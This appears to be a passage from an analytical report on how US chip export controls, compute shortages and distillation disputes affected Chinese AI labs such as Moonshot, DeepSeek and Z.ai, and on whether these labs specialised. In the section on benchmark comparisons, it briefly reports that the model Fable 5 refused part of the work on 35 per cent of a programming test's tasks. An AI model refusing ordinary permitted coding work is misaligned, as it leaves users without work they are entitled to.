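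Z.ai and DeepSeek then closed much of the gap with K3. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists K3 at 157.4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, GLM-5.3 at 155.6 and the August version of V4-Pro at 155.3. GLM-5.2 had scored 151.8 and the first V4-Pro 149.1. V4-Pro's six-point rise within one generation probably came from better post-training, which takes far less compute than pretraining a new model.

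Estimates in months vary much more. DeepSeek put itself about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier because V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), which had models play the board game Risk against each other under time limits, suggests a much longer lag. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, did about as well as GPT-4.1 and somewhat worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released 10 to 13 months earlier, depending on which release date one counts. The calculation in the section on compute and technique gave 11 months for a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute, so neither estimate is implausible.

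The Risk result is a poor basis for a date, though. GPT-5.1 beat OpenAI's newer models in the same game, so a similar comparison could make those models look older than GPT-5.1. The time limit also rewards speed, which most tests don't measure. DeepSeek's estimate has the opposite bias, because V4-Pro reached its scores by writing longer chains of reasoning. On an untimed test, a lab can make up for a weaker model with more inference.

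Results also depend on who runs the test. Moonshot itself ran many of the comparisons in its launch post, with different software around each model. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, it reported 42 per cent for K3 and 35 per cent for Fable 5. But Fable 5 had refused part of the work on 35 per cent of the tasks, which then went to a weaker model, and Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. Independent ratings can change quickly. K3 trailed Fable 5 on GDPval-AA by 92 points in the launch post and by 61 in the model card, which quotes ratings from 23 July.

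A lab that releases a flagship model every six months is closest to its rivals on launch day, so the measured gap can vary by half a year depending on the date of the comparison. If K3 was three months behind when it came out in July, Moonshot's best model would be nine months behind by the following January, just before the next release. Most published comparisons appear right after a launch, when the gap is narrowest.

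### Paused subscriptions and capped chats

Moonshot's K3 topped WebDev Arena, a blind comparison of coding ability, within hours of its launch on 16 July. Moonshot then paused new subscriptions because it lacked compute, before it had released the parameters that would let other companies host the model. genaiassembling reports this without giving a source.

The evidence about DeepSeek is better, since many users posted the notices they received. Users of the app and website began to report new restrictions on 15 November, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026). Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) adds that some reached a daily limit after less than two hours and that DeepSeek cut the longest single input to about 40,000 characters. Users could not continue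 conversations left idle for seven days, or for only 72 hours in some cases. DeepSeek had not published any general rules for the limits.

These caps apply to free users. Developers who pay by the token have separate limits (冀, 2026, *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了*), and the app offers no paid subscription. DeepSeek has never tried very hard to make money from its app, and it could have slowed its research instead of limiting free use, so the caps partly reflect its priorities. But the shortage of compute also seems real. DeepSeek's service had at least five partial outages or faults between the start of October and mid-November, including one that lasted five hours. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that the team knew how to train its models but was held back by compute.

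Serving a model to users can soon take as much arithmetic as training it did. Inference takes a third as much arithmetic per token as training, so the totals match once a model of any size has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For V4-Flash, that would be 96 trillion tokens. Its successor, V4.1 Flash, processed 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week to 15 November, up from 15.8 trillion in a week in mid-September. At the November rate, processing 96 trillion tokens would take about 11 days.

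The true figure for DeepSeek's own chips is lower, because OpenRouter can send requests to other hosting companies and many tokens belong to prompts the system has already processed. It can look up the stored results for these instead of recomputing them, which Moonshot reports doing for more than 90 per cent of the input in coding work. However, OpenRouter's total leaves out DeepSeek's app and website, and chips do much less useful arithmetic per second when generating answers than when training models.

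User demand is also harder to schedule than training. A training run has a known size, and a lab with half the chips can run it for twice as long without outsiders noticing. Users want answers immediately, and nobody can predict how many users there will be on launch day, so a shortage tends to show up first in serving them, even at a lab where research uses most of the compute.

Memory adds to the problem for a model as large as K3. At 4 bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 H100s, and serving users takes more. Moonshot recommends running it on groups of at least 64 chips with fast links between them. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts with the low price of R1. A high price is another way to ration scarce chips,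 though Moonshot may simply have charged what customers would pay.

DeepSeek reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in October, and investors expect most of it to go into computing infrastructure. How much this relieves the computing shortage depends on which chips DeepSeek is allowed to buy.

### What distillation can replace

Chinese labs have also saved compute through distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the answers of a stronger one, the teacher.

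Labs do this with their own models all the time. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and work as an agent, and then distilled them into one model. The student writes an answer, and at each position the training program compares the student's probability for every token in the vocabulary with the teacher's:

loss = Σ p(student) × ln(p(student) / p(teacher))

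The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so a single position gives the student much more information than one correct token would. This method needs the teacher's full probabilities, but a customer of a closed American model normally gets only the text of the answer, often without the reasoning that led to it.

American labs object to distillation of their models without permission. In September, Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and OpenAI alleged that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). American labs have also accused Z.ai of unauthorized distillation.

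If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, they would total 115 billion tokens, about a third of one per cent of what V4-Pro trained on and far too little to replace pretraining. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated only about 5.3 million answers in its entire reinforcement learning run. Most of those were presumably of little use, whereas a strong teacher model's answers are mostly good from the start. Distillation can therefore spare a lab much of the trial and error of post-training. The teacher's owner also supplies the chips that generate the answers, so a lab that cannot buy enough chips can in effect buy some of their output.

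A student model still needs a capable base model to learn from such answers, and it is unlikely to surpass its teacher by copying alone. Moonshot also did a great deal of its own training for K3. According to genaiassembling, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated virtual machines for training and testing the model, and distilled K3 from nine teacher models it had built in-house. This does not settle the dispute, because those teachers could have been trained on text from Claude. How much of K3's performance came from American models is unknown.

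The Chinese labs have said little in response. DeepSeek had denied deliberately adding OpenAI's answers to V3's training text. Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about distillation and delays in November.

By then OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that these safeguards had slowed its work. The person said Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead, whose latest releases were good enough substitutes. Safeguards at some companies can therefore slow a lab without stopping it if another company's comparable model is easier to copy.

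### The delays reported in November

Reuters described the consequences on 26 November, in a story published as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, that month and had not done so. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it lost its overseas compute entirely. That would move Kimi K4 from about January 2027 to the middle of the year. Every one of these claims comes from people whom Reuters did not name:

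| Delay | Cause given | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missed its November date | Safeguards against distillation, in part | Two people on the delay, one on the cause |
| GLM-5.5 may slip to early 2027 or later | The November rule on rented chips | One person |
| Moonshot's work has slowed | Safeguards against distillation | One person |
| Kimi K4 may slip to mid-2027 | Complete loss of overseas compute | People familiar with the matter |

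The chip rule took effect only on 19 November and gave existing data centres three months to comply, so it can hardly have delayed a model due that month. The safeguards better explain the delay up to then, although the source called them only part of the reason. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as GLM-5, and a lab making that jump with scarce chips could easily fall behind for ordinary reasons. Staff may also prefer to blame the US government or Anthropic for a missed deadline.

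The effect of the chip rule is still mostly a forecast. Early signs have appeared in the rental market, where Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones and the rent of a B300 fell by 7 per cent in November, to $7.19 an hour. The rule and the safeguards affect different stages of the labs' work. Safeguards make post-training slower and more expensive, while a loss of rented chips would affect pretraining, experiments and serving. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the two as a joint attack on methods the labs had long relied on.

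Moonshot's forecast also gives a rough idea of how much of its compute it rents. If each major release needs a fixed amount of compute, doubling the interval between releases implies that Moonshot has lost about half its supply. It could still rent about 760 H200s in one data centre without a licence. A run of the size assumed for K3 would take about two and a half years on those chips, so they would be useful for experiments and smaller models but not for K4. Even if K4 came out no further behind its rivals than K3 did, Moonshot's best model would be six months older when it was replaced after a twelve-month interval than after a six-month one.

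Moonshot has been trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Reuters' sources. Renting there offers limited relief because the rule's threshold also applies to European data centres. Z.ai is less exposed because it has already switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. On 23 November it also released GLM-5.4, a stopgap built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion.

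## Have hardware limits changed which AI work Chinese labs do?

The delays of 2026 suggest that a chip shortage can slow a lab down. A lab can respond by doing less of everything, or by moving its engineers to work that needs less computing power. A change in the mix of work counts as specialisation only if it lasts and is measured relative to labs elsewhere. Many commentators think Chinese labs have specialised. There is good evidence of a shift towards work on Chinese chips, mixed evidence of one towards efficiency research and open-weight models, and poor evidence of a retreat from large models.

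### Why scarce chips might change the mix

The argument has four steps:

1. What a lab can achieve depends on both its chips and the efficiency of its methods.
2. The US controls limit the chips a Chinese lab can buy, but not the engineers it can hire or the papers they can read.
3. A lab with many engineers and few chips gains more from work that saves chips than from work that uses them up, so it moves engineers to the chip-saving work.
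4. If the shortage lasts, the lab's skills, software and customers come to depend on that work, and the shift may outlast the shortage.

China has many AI researchers. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. That figure probably includes Chinese researchers working in the United States.

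A technique that makes a lab 10 per cent more efficient is worth as much as 10 per cent more chips. At $30,000 per chip, that is $30 million for a Chinese lab with 10,000 chips and $300 million for an American lab with 100,000. The American lab therefore gains more in money, unless the Chinese lab would pay over ten times the market price for extra chips. But the Chinese lab has fewer other uses for its engineers, because it can run few of the enormous experiments that they could work on at an American lab.

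The argument makes a prediction about each kind of work:

| Kind of work | Predicted change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency research | More | Engineers' time replaces chips |
| Software for Chinese chips | More | The United States cannot simply stop their sale |
| Open-weight models | More | Other companies supply the chips that run them |
| Applications and robotics | More | Smaller models may be good enough |
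| The largest training runs | Less | They occupy many chips at once |
| Experiments that need a lot of compute | Less | They compete with final runs and users for chips |

If hardware limits changed which AI work Chinese labs do, those labs should be doing more of certain kinds of work than they did before October 2022, and more than American labs did over the same period. Comparing Chinese labs only with themselves before and after the controls would be misleading, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule and changed what AI researchers everywhere worked on.

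### Efficiency research

Chan testified that efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese labs than at American ones, "largely out of necessity". His examples included mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek's sparse attention and Moonshot's linear attention. He also cited quantisation, storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. Alibaba has pushed 4-bit versions of its Qwen models, and Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run in 4 bits.

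But Chan adds that American labs and chipmakers are developing 4-bit formats too. His examples show that Chinese labs do a lot of efficiency work, but they don't measure how much more of it these labs do than their rivals. Secrecy also distorts the comparison, because DeepSeek describes its methods in detail, while an American lab with the same methods may publish nothing. According to CSIS, US firms had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques and kept them private, although others were new.

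Published research offers a larger sample. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for six topics related to saving compute. These were compression, inference, training efficiency, memory, running models on small devices, and fine-tuning that adjusts only a few of a model's parameters. For each topic and quarter, they calculated:

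change = (China − US) in that quarter − (China − US) in the third quarter of 2022

The study concludes that China's relative emphasis on these topics increased after the October 2022 controls. It appears to be the only published comparison of Chinese and American AI research topics before and after that date, but it has a basic flaw, because its formula uses the number of contributions from each country rather than their share of that country's research.

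Suppose China and the United States each start with 10,000 contributions a quarter, 10 per cent of them on efficiency. China's contributions then grow to 20,000 and America's to 15,000, with efficiency still at 10 per cent in both. The formula gives an increase of 500, although neither country has changed the share of its work on efficiency. The example is realistic, since Jin and colleagues report that China's AI research grew sharply relative to America's. They also count each author separately, so a paper with ten Chinese authors counts ten times, and larger teams would raise the total too.

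A better measure would be a ratio of shares:

specialisation = (efficiency papers / all AI papers in China) / (efficiency papers / all AI papers in the US)

In the example, this stays at 1. A lasting rise after October 2022 would be evidence for the thesis, but no published study seems to have calculated it. The data would also have to start earlier than Jin and colleagues' sample, which begins only nine months before the controls, too late to show whether a trend was already under way. (The caption of their chart gives a baseline in 2020, but their description of the method gives 2022.) Their sample also mixes company labs with universities, which are short of chips in both countries.

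Even a perfect count of papers would not fully show whether hardware limits have changed which work Chinese labs do, because efficiency methods spread between labs. American labs can use the techniques DeepSeek publishes, and CSIS reports that they have. Chinese and American models can therefore be similar even if their developers spent their time differently.

### Large runs and costly experiments

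Chinese labs still appear to be pursuing scale in 2026. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both have more than a trillion parameters, and Moonshot used its gains in efficiency to train a larger model rather than to train one of the same size more cheaply.

These labs used less compute than the parameter counts suggest, though, because a mixture-of-experts model uses few of its parameters for each token. That design is itself a way to save compute. DeepSeek's training compute also grew more slowly between V3 and V4-Pro than the rate assumed for the leading American lab. Chinese labs are training smaller models than they could with more chips, but this is a difference in scale rather than in the type of work they do. They would be specialising only if they devoted a smaller share of their compute to large runs.

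In the few available figures, from Denain and Wu's comparison, Z.ai and MiniMax spent a larger share of their research and development compute budgets on final training runs than OpenAI did, and a smaller share on experiments and other development. This fits the prediction about experiments but contradicts the one about large runs. But three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI was far bigger, so it could run more experiments for each model it released.

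Fewer experiments would also weaken the prediction about efficiency. An article in The Wire China argues that scarce compute may encourage efficient methods but also limits the experiments and scaling labs need to discover them. This limit is a serious problem because the experiments at MIT suggested that some of the most valuable techniques show their benefits only at large scale. A lab can assign more people to efficiency and still find fewer improvements because it cannot test their ideas.

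DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2023 interview quoted by CSIS that the company had always wanted to run larger experiments and obtain as much computing power as possible. A DeepSeek job advertisement described artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI as capable as people across most tasks, as "the violent beauty of model x data x computing power".

### Software for Chinese chips

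The evidence for the thesis is stronger in the labs' work to adapt models to different chips. Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to seven families of Chinese chips, and DeepSeek worked with Huawei's engineers before it released V4. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* calls V4 the first leading Chinese model designed from the outset to run well on Chinese chips, though it describes the hardware used to train V4 as contested. American labs also adapt their software to chips other than Nvidia's, including Google's and Amazon's, but they have little reason to adapt it to Huawei's.

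Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market. Chan cites estimates that Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI chips in 2025, about half of those from Huawei. A forecast in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts the Chinese share at 50 per cent in 2026. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips that year, and Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips.

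Sales figures overstate how much AI work runs on these chips. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be unused. State-owned companies bought many chips and ran their data centres badly, and Miller suggests some may have bought the chips for political reasons. A leading lab can therefore be short of usable chips while chips elsewhere in China go unused.

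Trade data show a similar shift in chipmaking. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) compares monthly exports of products covered by the US controls with exports of other products, from 2017 to August 2024. After the controls, other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by an average of 66.2 per cent, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent for Japan. Chinese factories may have been replacing American machines, stockpiling before other governments imposed their own controls, or expanding as Beijing had long planned.

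The Chinese government has also created some of the scarcity itself. It told customs officers to block the H200 soon after Washington cleared the chip for sale, according to AI Central. Labs that adapt their software to Huawei's chips are therefore responding to two governments, and have to allow for sudden changes in the rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial". A lab that expected to lose access to Nvidia's chips at any moment would have reason to support several Chinese chips, even in a year when it had enough of both kinds.

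### Open-weight models

When a lab publishes its model's parameters, other companies can run the model on their own chips. A company that built a setup like the one DeepSeek uses for V3 would serve users with hundreds of chips that DeepSeek did not have to supply. Outside developers also improve the model at their own expense.

Jin and colleagues tried to measure those improvements with test results for 1,981 American and Chinese models, 189 of them official releases and 1,792 adapted versions. The best adapted version often matched or beat the official model, especially among small models. But there were more than nine adapted versions for each official one, and if each had an even chance of scoring higher by luck, the best of nine would beat the original 99.8 per cent of the time. The gain was smallest for large models, so outside developers can do little to replace the compute that a lab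 lacks for a model like K3.

Chinese labs have embraced open release. Alibaba published more than 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and Z.ai and Moonshot became more open over time. *The Open Weight Advantage* quotes the chief executive of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as saying that Chinese models account for 41 per cent of its downloads. It is less clear whether the chip controls caused this shift.

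Jin and colleagues approached it with six sources: Chinese policy documents, a database of model releases, activity records from the code-sharing site GitHub, AI preprints, evidence of which companies their authors worked for, and US patents. Their main test uses GitHub, where a developer who wants to use or change a project makes a copy called a fork. They counted forks of language-model projects in the weeks around four US policy dates:

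- the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking
- the first AI chip controls, on 7 October 2022
- the tighter controls of 17 October 2023
- the further controls of 2 December 2024

Around these dates, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 among developers they associate with China, or one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 among those they associate with the United States. The gap between the countries was widest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

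The weak point of Jin and colleagues' study is that they infer a fork's country from the time of day. They assign a fork to China if it happened in the first 18 hours and to the United States if it happened in the last six. If the clock is Universal Time, which GitHub's records normally use, the hours assigned to China include the whole European and Indian working day and the morning in New York. Having three times as many hours could by itself produce a threefold difference. The actual difference is twelvefold, so something else must contribute, but it could be developers in Europe or India.

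The dates also make the results harder to interpret. The baseline for each event is the week before it, and the week before 7 October 2022 was almost exactly China's National Day holiday. Chinese developers would have become more active afterwards even without the US rule. Jin and colleagues also compare language-model projects with other projects, which should remove much of the holiday effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 don't include that correction. The five weeks after the December 2024 rule included the release of DeepSeek-V3, which gave developers an obvious reason to copy code. Jin and colleagues discarded the most extreme 1 per cent of values, which may reduce this problem without removing it.

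Forks show which models developers wanted to use, so even better data on them would not explain why labs published those models. China's government encouraged open development in its "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 and in its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, both before the controls. Meta published its Llama models despite having plenty of chips, and CSIS explains that Meta could justify the cost through its social media and advertising business. Alibaba is well supplied with chips by Chinese standards but publishes more models than most of its competitors. It also sells cloud computing, so it can earn money when customers run its free models on its servers. Open release helps a lab that is short of chips, but these cases suggest that other motives can be enough for a lab to publish its models.

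### Applications and robots

According to Chan, Chinese policymakers and China's AI industry as a whole care less about reaching AGI first than about putting AI to use. A national programme called "AI Plus" promotes its use in manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services. Robotics is a particular priority. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO are trying out humanoids on assembly lines. Local governments have helped set up centres where people operate robots to produce training data.

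Chan attributes this focus to limited compute and capital as well as to Beijing's priorities. The priorities came first, since China published its national AI plan in 2017, five years before the chip controls. China also already had the factories and electronics suppliers that make robots cheaper to build. The government would probably have backed robotics even with unlimited Nvidia chips. Chan also notes that American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the AI models that control robots, so China's clearest advantage is in making the machines.

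The labs that build China's large language models have not become robot companies. DeepSeek can keep training language models while Unitree builds humanoids, so the country's mix of AI work can shift without any one lab changing direction. China's robotics work may therefore be a sign of national specialisation, but it is poor evidence of how labs respond to scarce chips.

The prediction about applications also does not account for how much their chip needs vary. A hospital or factory may manage with a small model, but an application that millions of people use every day needs many chips for inference. Miller concludes that by mid-2025 the controls had done little to hold back the quality of Chinese models but may have made them harder to deploy at scale. He cites DeepSeek's restrictions on access after R1, and a Tencent executive who warned that chip shortages could slow the adoption of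 AI. He thinks China would be better placed if most of AI's value came from specialised tools that need less compute, but this does not establish that Chinese labs have moved towards such tools.

### What earlier restrictions did to Chinese companies

Research on other US restrictions offers better comparisons than anything yet published about AI labs. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security drafted a list of 77 product categories but removed 18 before the rule took effect. The economists could then compare companies that had imported products from any of the 59 restricted categories with companies that had imported only products from the 18 removed categories.

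The restricted companies' imports of the controlled goods fell by 55.4 per cent in value, even counting purchases from other countries. Relative to the comparison group, their spending on research and development rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Patents related to the restricted goods rose by 65.1 per cent and patents on other subjects by 41.6 per cent, so at face value the ratio of related to other patents increased by only about 17 per cent. The companies did more research of nearly every kind, which is evidence against narrow specialisation.

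Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, by contrast, related patents rose by 361 per cent, while other patents did not change significantly. The increase was from about one related patent a year for every 50 companies to about one for every 11. If AI follows the same pattern, labs that use chips would broaden their research, while companies that make chips would specialise in replacing Nvidia's. The rapid growth of Huawei's and Cambricon's chip businesses fits this.

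The increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues matched each restricted company with a similar one, but the increases in patents remained significant. The bureau had also considered whether other countries sold a product when it decided which products to remove, so the two groups of goods differed from the start. AI labs also differ from the companies of 2007 because they need chips to test new ideas, whereas a manufacturer that loses an imported component can still design a replacement.

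Companies on the Entity List, which restricts a much wider range of goods, fared worse. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), matched listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14.0 per cent after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, while the others filed more patents than before.

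| Study | US restriction | Companies directly affected | Chinese companies or fields that supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Particular goods, 2007 | Patents up 41.3% | Related patents up 361% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Patents down 9.9% | Modest rise in patents |
| Han and colleagues | Sanctions on companies | Less innovation | More productive, more original research |

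The last row comes from Han, Jiang and Mei, who also found that innovation fell among companies downstream of sanctioned companies. Results for the companies directly affected differ across the three studies, but in all three, innovation increased among their suppliers.

Several papers cited in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) contradict the World Bank's result, finding more innovation at companies on the Entity List. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa themselves found that listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent and employment by 33 per cent. Cao and colleagues found opposite effects on patents for companies with and without American partners, so the result may depend on which companies a study includes. DeepSeek's technical staff appear to have been educated and trained almost entirely in China, according to CSIS, so losing American collaborators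 would probably have mattered less to the company than losing chips.

None of these studies covers the kinds of work AI labs choose between. Patents are also a poor measure of research at labs that publish their methods in technical reports. The studies make it plausible that restrictions can increase research, but they offer little evidence that users of a restricted product narrow what they work on.

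### Did the controls cause the efficiency work?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made the strongest claim soon after DeepSeek released R1. It argued that "scarcity fosters innovation" and described China's efficient training methods as a direct result of the controls. According to Brookings, companies with plenty of computing power feel less pressure to use it well, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not succeed just by adding more chips.

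Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report on DeepSeek, calls such arguments "deeply flawed". Every leading lab was already pursuing efficiency and had a huge financial incentive to, as the 10 per cent saving illustrates. DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had worked obsessively on computing efficiency before the controls began, because speed matters in high-frequency trading. Allen also objects that such arguments leave out how much further Chinese labs might have got with more chips.

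But Allen concedes that the argument is "in one sense true", in that DeepSeek prioritised efficiency, particularly methods suited to the H800, because that was the most attractive research open to it. He denies that the controls created efficiency research or helped China overall. This is consistent with the specialisation thesis, which is only that the controls changed which problems engineers chose to work on.

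Some of DeepSeek's choices look like responses to the rules. Its engineers designed much of V3's training around the H800's slow links, and Z.ai later changed a setting that it thought DeepSeek had chosen to suit that chip. A general wish to save money doesn't easily explain these details. But they are ways to fit a model to a particular chip, and a lab with different chips would soon drop them.

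The broader techniques have less to do with export controls. Mixture-of-experts was well known before DeepSeek-V3, and the French company Mistral, which faces no ban on Nvidia's chips, has also released open-weight mixture-of-experts models. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The decline began before DeepSeek was founded, and companies outside China contributed to it. Export controls may have given DeepSeek's engineers an extra reason to work on efficiency, but so many other people were working on it that the controls' effect is hard to isolate.

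### Money, policy and competition

A shortage of money could produce much the same behaviour as a shortage of chips. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, by Chan's figures. Microsoft's figure is about 4.5 times Alibaba's yearly average. The best estimate of the gap in computing power between the US and China is similar, at about fivefold, so lower spending could explain much of that gap even without export controls.

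The shortages of chips and capital are hard to separate, because Alibaba might spend more if it could buy better chips. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Chinese buyers are also willing to pay far more than the usual price for H200 servers, which indicates that many want chips they cannot get. But DeepSeek had a rich parent, and Chan thinks limited capital particularly constrains startups. Magic, the American company that matched the loss of V4-Pro's base version with about a fiftieth of the compute, faced no export controls. This suggests that a small budget can be enough to make a lab concentrate on efficiency.

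Competition inside China also favours cheap models. CSIS quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote in 2018 that rampant copying forced Chinese internet companies to keep improving their products and to control costs. Labs in such a market would want low inference costs even if they had all the chips they needed. Publishing models openly adds to the pressure to cut costs, because any company with enough chips can offer the same model at a lower price.

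Government policy is the best alternative explanation for the work on Chinese chips. According to Chan, China adopted a plan in 2014 to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030. But he argues that US restrictions under the first Trump administration and the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 greatly increased its urgency. The two causes reinforced each other, because the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and Beijing gave them another by keeping foreign chips out.

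The November 2026 rule on rented chips could help separate these causes, because it affects Chinese labs unequally. Moonshot reportedly depended on Nvidia chips abroad for K3, while Z.ai already runs part of a data centre on Chinese chips. Both labs are under the same government, serve similar customers and can read the same published research. If scarce chips determine what a lab works on, Moonshot should now move further than Z.ai towards smaller models, experiments that need less computing power, and Chinese hardware. If Moonshot instead trains K4 at the planned size but releases it later, that would suggest the shortage has slowed its work more than it has changed what it works on.
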